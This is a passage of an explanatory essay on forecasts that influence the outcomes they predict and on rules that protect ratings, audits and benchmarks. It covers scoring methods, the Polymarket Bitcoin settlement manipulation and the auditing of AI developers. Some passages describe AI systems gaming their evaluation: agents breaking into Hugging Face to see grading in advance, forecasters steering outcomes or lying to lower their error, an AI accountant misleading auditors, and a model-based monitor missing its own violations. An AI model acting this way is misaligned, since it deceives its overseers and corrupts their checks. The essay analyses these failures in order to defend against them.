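A developer can use real outcomes and still remove the forecast's influence by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, the system's answer goes to an automatic scorer and people never see it. Otherwise people see the answer, but the system gets no reward for it. The reward is

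R′ = I × R,

where R is the ordinary score and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if it did not. A system that can't tell in advance whether people will see its answer does best by always giving the one that would be most accurate if they didn't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram, in which no path leads from the world where people read the answer to the reward.

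The downgrade forecaster would therefore announce 30%. If the agency rates 2,000 companies and the developer withholds a random 5% of the forecasts, she gets 100 clean labels a year.

| | Withhold 5% | Withhold 50% | Withhold all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels a year | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Years needed for 10,000 clean labels | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard error of one year's Brier score | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
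| Companies with a published forecast | 1,900 | 1,000 | 0 |

With 100 clean labels, an improvement of the 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues achieved is only about 1.4 times the standard error, so the developer could easily miss it.

The 1,900 published forecasts are still useful for measuring influence. If the model announces 30% for every company, the agency downgrades about 45% of the companies with published forecasts and 30% of the others. Samples of these sizes have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points, so she would probably notice this gap of about 15. She would usually miss a gap of five points.

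The method assumes that a withheld forecast has no effect, and the developer can't guarantee this when the scorer is an outside institution. Analysts who have read 1,900 forecasts may be able to guess the missing ones, or they may use a similar model of their own. A published warning about one company can also hurt its suppliers, including some whose forecasts the developer withheld. Comparing the published and withheld groups would then understate the forecasts' influence, because the forecasts affected both groups.

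It may also be hard to keep the forecasts secret. If a withheld forecast gave a hospital a 95% chance of a downgrade, the hospital's lenders and patients would have a strong case for seeing it. But if the developer released the most alarming forecasts, the forecasts still withheld would no longer be a random sample.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which people read every answer. The system predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, then gives the answer that would be most accurate in that case. Every company gets a forecast, but there are no outcomes from unread forecasts to check whether the system's prediction of the unread case is correct.

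In either version, readers need to know that the published forecast of 30% correctly gives the chance of a downgrade if nobody reads the forecast. An evaluator who compared it with the 45% of companies that the agency downgraded would wrongly conclude that the model underestimated the risk.

### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to publish a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose the government introduces social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and a forecast of few cases with it are both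 correct whatever the government does.

The paper proves that a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the condition blocks every causal path from the forecast to the outcome. The downgrade forecaster could use the interest rate that lenders charge as its condition, and announce, for example, a 30% chance of a downgrade if the rate stays the same and 50% if lenders raise it by two points. These numbers account for everything lenders do in response, but not for analysts who copy the forecast, because that path bypasses the interest rate. Adding "if the analysts read this" as a condition wouldn't help, since their decision depends on which number they read.

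Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a company's downgrade, and the true chance of one is 50% if the lender renews the company's loan and 80% if it refuses. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the lender renews, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 90% for renewal and 80% for refusal, the lender refuses, and the expected error falls to 0.16. The false forecast can't be checked because the lender never renews the loan.

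Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all options and outcomes alike. A lender could avoid it by sometimes choosing at random and giving more weight to the scores for rarely chosen options. But it would have to make some loans it expected to go badly, and the rarer those loans were, the more data it would need.

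The conditional forecasts paper suggests scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast. If n similar companies receive the same forecast p under the same condition, and the agency downgrades a share s of them, the score is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

where lower is better. The second term corrects for chance variation in s. Suppose the forecaster from the original example announces 100% for 50 companies and the agency downgrades 40. The score is 0.037. If it announces 60% and the agency downgrades 30, the score is −0.005. The honest forecast now wins, whereas ordinary squared error favoured the exaggerated one.

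This method needs at least two comparable cases for each condition, and many more for a precise score. A developer may find enough cases among corporate ratings, but probably not for a country's rating or a major trial. When more than one forecast would be honest, the method also gives them all the same expected score. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run would both get zero.

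### Competing forecasters

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster that steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable outcome gains nothing, because the others become more accurate too.

In the loan example, suppose one forecaster honestly reports that renewal carries a 50% risk and the other claims 90%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the lender judges each option by its most favourable forecast, so it uses the 50% figure and renews. The liar's expected squared error is 0.41 and its rival's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.16. Even if the lender had believed the lie and refused, the liar would have gained nothing, because both forecasters would have had an error of 0.16.

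Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this kind of zero-sum scoring rule guarantees that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best option and every forecaster is honest about that option. Their forecasts for the other options may still be wrong. No other scoring rule that treats all options, outcomes and forecasters alike gives this guarantee.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how forecasts affected decisions. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but average accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Average accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving with competition. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model also removed steering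 the model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which forecasts could not affect decisions.

The main weakness is that this method assumes the forecasters know the same things. If a rival knows nothing and always announces 50%, its expected squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives, so it can once again gain by steering the outcome. Using two versions of one model reduces this problem, and Hudson's simulation still worked when the two versions made somewhat different forecasts.

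Competition between forecasters may help even when nobody can observe how rating analysts respond, although Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case. Suppose two forecasters announce 60% and 100%, and lenders and analysts react to the average. The chance of a downgrade is then 70%, and the forecasters' expected errors are 0.22 and 0.30, so the one that exaggerated loses. But if lenders and analysts trust only the forecaster that announced 100%, the chance is 80% and both expected errors are 0.20. If they reacted any more strongly, the exaggerator would win, because its influence would move the chance of a downgrade further from its rival's 60%. A forecaster that can talk to analysts, lobby the agency or trade the company's debt therefore has a reason to do so under competitive scoring.

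### Choosing influence openly

All these methods change which forecast scores best, but people can still react to the forecast. In the running example, the number of downgrades depends on what the developer rewards.

| What the developer rewards | Best forecast | Downgrades per 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error after publication | 100% | 800 |
| Matching the downgrade rate after publication | 60% | 600 |
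| Low squared error under the agency's frozen criteria | 37.5% | 488 |
| Accuracy if nobody had read the forecast | 30% | 450 |
| No published forecast | None | 300 |

The main objection to withholding forecasts, or limiting them to stated conditions, is that influence can be useful. A warning might lead a company to raise capital in time. If a developer withholds 5% of her warnings, 100 companies a year lose that chance. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask a system about future risks usually want forecasts that help them prevent those risks.

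This is a real drawback, but rewarding the model for accuracy after publication is a poor way to get useful influence, because it favours predictable outcomes whether or not they are good. If people want a forecast to change events, they should decide which change they want and set a separate objective for it.

A developer could have the forecaster estimate the effects of each way to share its analysis, then have an accountable person choose among them. Suppose the forecaster estimates a 30% chance that a company will be downgraded if nobody sees the analysis, 45% if lenders see it, and 20% if the company's managers see it a month before lenders do. That person could then choose to tell the managers first. The developer scores the forecaster only on accuracy and adds a competing forecaster to remove the incentive to tilt the choice. This keeps most of the useful influence, and everyone can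 see who chose it. The method works only if the forecaster can estimate the effects of each choice, which may require some experiments with real companies.

The conditional forecasts paper combines the two objectives in one score. The forecaster earns a payment based on how well the decision turns out for the user, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the user to a worse but more predictable one. Manso's fee for rating agencies gives priority to accuracy instead.

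Someone still has to define a good outcome, and a careless definition would bring back the original problem. If the objective is fewer downgrades, the system can succeed by persuading analysts to overlook weak companies. An objective based on missed debt payments is harder to satisfy that way, but the developer may have to wait years for the results.

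## Rules that protect the institutions

Changing how a developer scores forecasts does not protect an institution whose analysts copy those forecasts or whose clients send it false accounts. Audit firms, rating agencies and benchmark administrators have their own defences. Lawmakers and regulators added most of them after scandals in which people with money at stake influenced a label.

### Auditors and their clients

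The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002, bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. They can't keep a client's books or design its accounting systems, because they would then be checking their own work. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. The company still pays the auditor, but independent directors on an audit committee hire the auditor and set the fee. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

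It is hard to tell how much the Act improved audits, because it applied to almost every listed company at about the same time. Restatements of published accounts rose until 2006 and then fell sharply. The rise probably came from closer checking, but the fall could reflect either better accounts or less checking.

Inspections have also had problems. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, then revised their paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Much like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, the KPMG staff sought advance information about how they would be graded.

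### Why borrowers still pay for ratings

US rules bar anyone who sells ratings or negotiates fees from taking part in rating decisions. An agency can't rate a product it helped design, or a borrower that supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. If an analyst leaves to work for a borrower she has rated, the agency has to review her recent ratings of that borrower.

The 10% limit rarely affects the largest agencies, which have thousands of clients. The other rules keep analysts away from fee negotiations, but an analyst still knows that borrowers pay her employer. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies are slower to downgrade their most profitable clients, which suggests that this separation isn't enough.

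Making investors pay for ratings instead also has drawbacks. Ratings leak to people who haven't paid, and investors who already own a bond also want it rated highly. In 2010 Congress asked the SEC to study a third option, in which a public board would assign an agency to each new structured product, such as a package of loans. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system.

A pollution experiment in India provides good evidence that assigning auditors can work. In the state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a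 factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than creditworthiness.

### From estimates to transactions

In 2013, after the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, administrators should base a benchmark on real transactions in an active market where possible, limit the use of judgement, and control conflicts of interest among the people who supply data.

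The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. SOFR is the median interest rate on these loans, which total more than a trillion dollars a day, weighted by the size of each loan. If a trader makes a $1 billion loan at an absurdly high rate, it counts for no more than a thousandth of the total, and how far the rate is above the median makes no difference. Under LIBOR, a bank could shift the average with a single false estimate, at no immediate cost.

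This makes SOFR much harder to manipulate. But LIBOR reflected the risk that a bank might fail, and a loan backed by government debt carries very little of that risk, so the reform protected the label partly by changing what it measured. A developer could do the same by training a model on missed payments instead of ratings, if she could wait for that data.

Basing a benchmark on real transactions doesn't always prevent manipulation. Currency traders manipulated a benchmark calculated from trades made in a one-minute window at 4 p.m. in London, and in 2015 its administrator widened the window to five minutes.

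### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The clearest evidence on averaging comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). In February 2026, Polymarket launched a bet on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who holds the bet can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the deadline to push the price past the starting level.

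The bet relies on a price from Chainlink, a service that collects prices from many exchanges and combines them through several rounds of averages and medians. But traders quickly exploit any price difference between exchanges, which keeps the exchanges' prices close together. Moving the price on Binance, the largest exchange, can therefore move the combined price too.

After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period was about 50% higher than before any such bets existed. The increase was greatest when the outcome was still close to even, and part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds. Prices would not normally reverse like this if traders were acting on real news.

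Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10% of periods with the most unusual trading in the last ten seconds. They identified 821 accounts that had each made at least $2,000 in these periods. Over about two months, the accounts together gained $8.2 million in these periods, mostly from ordinary users, but roughly broke even in the other periods.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the bet on an average price, and it soon used the average over the last 60 seconds. Suppose Bitcoin is $5 below the starting level during that minute until a trader pushes it up by $12 for the last ten seconds. The final price is $7 above the starting level, so the trader would have won under the old rule. But the push raises the average by only $2, which leaves it $3 below the starting level, and the trader loses.

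| | Single price (20 May to 6 August) | 60-second average (14 August to 31 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Binance trading in the last ten seconds, compared with before the bets existed | 30% | 13% |
| How often an outcome with a chance of 10% or less won after a push towards it | 27% | 2.5% |
| How often such an outcome won in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Total profit in periods with a push, for 921 accounts that had profited before the change | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

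The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Any large burst of trading against the favourite, honest or not, will sometimes change the result, and averaging reduces the effect of every late movement. The researchers also chose the 921 accounts because they had already made money, so profits may have fallen partly because the earlier gains were luck. The drop in trading is more convincing, because someone trading Bitcoin for other reasons would not stop when Polymarket changed its rules. Publicity may have contributed to the drop, since the press reported the study's first version in July.

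Dai and colleagues found that pushes overturned many bets whose outcome had been almost certain. Dealers who had sold these bets might have been trading Bitcoin only to protect themselves, but they had almost nothing to protect, because a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the value of a nearly settled bet.

Longer bets also seem to help. Polymarket's 15-minute version used the same source and initially the same settlement rule, but trading in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%.

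These results are consistent with Hanson and Oprea's more reassuring model, because the manipulator in that model moves only the price of the bet, which other traders can profit by correcting. The Bitcoin traders moved the Bitcoin price used to settle the bet, so a trader who correctly judged Bitcoin's value could still lose.

Averaging works because a push lasts ten seconds and costs money. It would help less with a rating, because an analyst who is convinced by an AI system's argument may stay convinced for months. A developer could score forecasts against a company's average rating over two years, but she would wait longer for the scores, and the same argument could affect the rating for the whole period.

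### Drafts, disputes and second sources

After the unauthorised edit to its map of Myrnohrad, ISW began labelling unfinished work. When its team starts editing, a note now warns readers that the map isn't yet ISW's assessment for the day. A second note appears when the changes are final.

A developer who takes answers from the map can now wait for the second note. Waiting protects her from drafts and honest mistakes, but it would help less against an insider who edited the map overnight, while the previous day's note still marked it as final. Polymarket's newer rule, which requires a change to last through a full cycle of map updates, protects better against such an edit.

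Polymarket also allows time for disputes. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit, and others usually have about two hours to challenge it. If challenges continue, owners of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. This process helps when the evidence is public and the voters are neutral. But in March 2025, voters settled a $7 million bet on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine as "Yes" although the countries had not signed one. One holder had cast about a quarter of the votes.

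A borrower can appeal a rating, but the investors who rely on it can't, so appeals are more likely to correct harsh ratings than generous ones.

Some questions are better not asked because their outcomes are easy to manipulate. US law bars regulated exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". In September 2026, staff at the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told exchanges to presume that bets on whether a person will say a word or attend an event are open to manipulation. An exchange now needs a stronger case to list such a bet, according to *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026). The *FutureWorld* question about which words Google would say on its earnings call is of this type. But the guidance applies to exchanges, so a developer can still train a model on such questions.

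Requiring a second source can protect the first. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) points out that Fabian's report on the missile was only a 150-word post. Bettors would have had less reason to threaten him if the rules had required two other reporters to confirm what he wrote. A rule that two of three war maps must agree would have defeated the edit at ISW. However, such rules leave more questions without an answer, because sources may disagree or one may not report.

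### When every source uses the same model

Using several sources helps because they rarely make the same mistake. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a developer who accepts the majority answer will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose all three sources use the same language model to read the evidence, and in 8% of cases the model misleads all of them. In the other cases they make separate mistakes, often enough that each source is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

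| | Independent mistakes | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Each source is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| The majority of eleven is wrong | 0.03% | 8.0% |

Adding sources makes almost no difference in the second column, because the extra sources repeat the error. The shared model also makes the sources easier to influence. Someone who wanted a false answer would need only one document or argument that misled the model, and three matching answers would then look like strong confirmation.

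A developer could detect this by giving the three sources 1,000 test cases with known answers and counting how often all of them are wrong together. Each source's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same in both columns. All three should be wrong together about once if their mistakes are independent, but with the shared model it would happen about 80 times. The test is a better guide than the suppliers' names because models from different suppliers may still make similar mistakes. If the sources fail the test, she could add one in which a person examines the original evidence without using a model.

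The Bitcoin bet had a similar weakness, because the many exchanges that Chainlink consulted did not set their prices independently.

### The law on feedback loops

Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops ("biased outputs influencing input for future operations") and deal with any that remain.

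The EU has postponed this requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers still have no official European standard for testing a feedback loop.

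Article 15(4) will cover some of the systems most likely to affect institutional labels. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, and tools that assess a person's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness item covers only people, so it leaves out models that forecast downgrades of companies. Software that helps auditors isn't on the list either.

The wording is also open to dispute. A developer who retrains a model privately and releases it as a new version might argue that the released system doesn't keep learning. A forecast that causes the downgrade it predicts may not look "biased" to anyone who checks it against the outcome.

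Official guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything they issue, even if AI helped to write it. California requires any court that allows staff or judges to use generative AI to adopt a policy on its use that includes checks for accuracy and bias. These rules mainly address invented citations, confidentiality and bias. They would help catch a false statement in a judgment, but an accurate summary that presents one side's case more persuasively could pass every check.

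In the United States, auditors who use AI still have to follow the PCAOB's standards, which require enough reliable evidence and review by a more senior colleague. In 2025 the UK's audit regulator reported that the largest firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without measuring this, a firm might not notice that its auditors had started to agree with the software too often.

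### Rules that assume a human motive

Most protections against influence work by identifying people who could gain from it. This works poorly for an AI system, which owns no shares, earns no fee and has no relatives at the company.

| Protection | What it looks for | Does it cover influence by an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor independence | Fees, investments, jobs and family ties | Not directly |
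| US ban on misleading an auditor | A company officer, or someone under their direction, who knew or should have known | Only through a responsible person |
| Separation of rating analysts from sales | Staff who sell ratings or negotiate fees | No, because analysts can still read its forecasts |
| SOFR's median and the 60-second average | Nothing about who traded or why | Yes, if it influences the price by trading |
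| Article 15(4) | A high-risk system that keeps learning | Yes, for the listed uses |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on misleading auditors leaves a gap when an AI misleads them without being told to. A finance director who tells an AI accountant to hide a debt from the auditor breaks the law. But if training has taught the system to describe debts in a way that auditors tend to overlook, perhaps nobody told it to and nobody noticed. A court would then have to decide whether someone should have known. A company that never tests its system for this might have a better defence than one that does, which would discourage testing.

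The rule against auditors checking their own work has a similar gap. An audit firm can't keep its client's books, but the firm and the client can both buy the same AI model from another company. The model might then misclassify a lease in the accounts and approve the same mistake in the audit. The audit would lose much of its value as a second opinion, even though nobody has a forbidden financial interest.

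Regulators could close part of this gap by asking what a system's reward depends on, as they now do for a person's pay. If a developer rewarded the AI accountant for clean audit opinions, the company would have to tell the auditor. Disclosure would not reveal accidental influence, so protections that work whatever the motive, such as averaging and repeated measurement, would still be useful.

### Who audits the AI developers?

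AI developers will soon be audited too, and an auditor's opinion that a model is safe will be another institutional label. A developer could end up training its models to satisfy the auditor.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. In September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

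According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so they may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. The companies will write those standards themselves, whereas a company undergoing a financial audit can't write the accounting rules or the auditing standards.

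Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor, much as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. Some auditors want stricter rules. One argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the agreement and asks who will audit the auditors. Both work for firms that sell technology audits and might benefit from rules that keep competitors out, but the history of rating agencies suggests their concern is reasonable.

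An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the developer. The non-profit METR says it doesn't accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. It points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. It also says that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

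That last objection is more serious. METR could assign staff who have no friends at Anthropic, but an evaluator who can lose access after a critical report is much like an auditor who can lose a client. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asks whether Anthropic's approach will provide meaningful oversight. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Rules about fees would not settle that dispute, because it is about beliefs and loyalties.

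An annual audit may also be out of date when it appears, because the company may have already replaced the audited model. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Whoever pays, the auditor will need the developer's data, and may need its models as well. To find out whether the developer's AI agents have broken its safety rules, she might have to search millions of recorded actions, far more than people can read. If she uses the developer's own model to search them, it may miss the same violations it committed as an agent. The developer also controls which records she receives.

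She could test the search by hiding 100 known violations in the records and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 60, she knows it misses a lot and can try a model from another company. But the test only works if the hidden violations resemble real ones, and it can't reveal records the company never gave her. To check for those, she would need to give the agents tasks of her own, record what they do, and see whether the same actions appear in the company's files.
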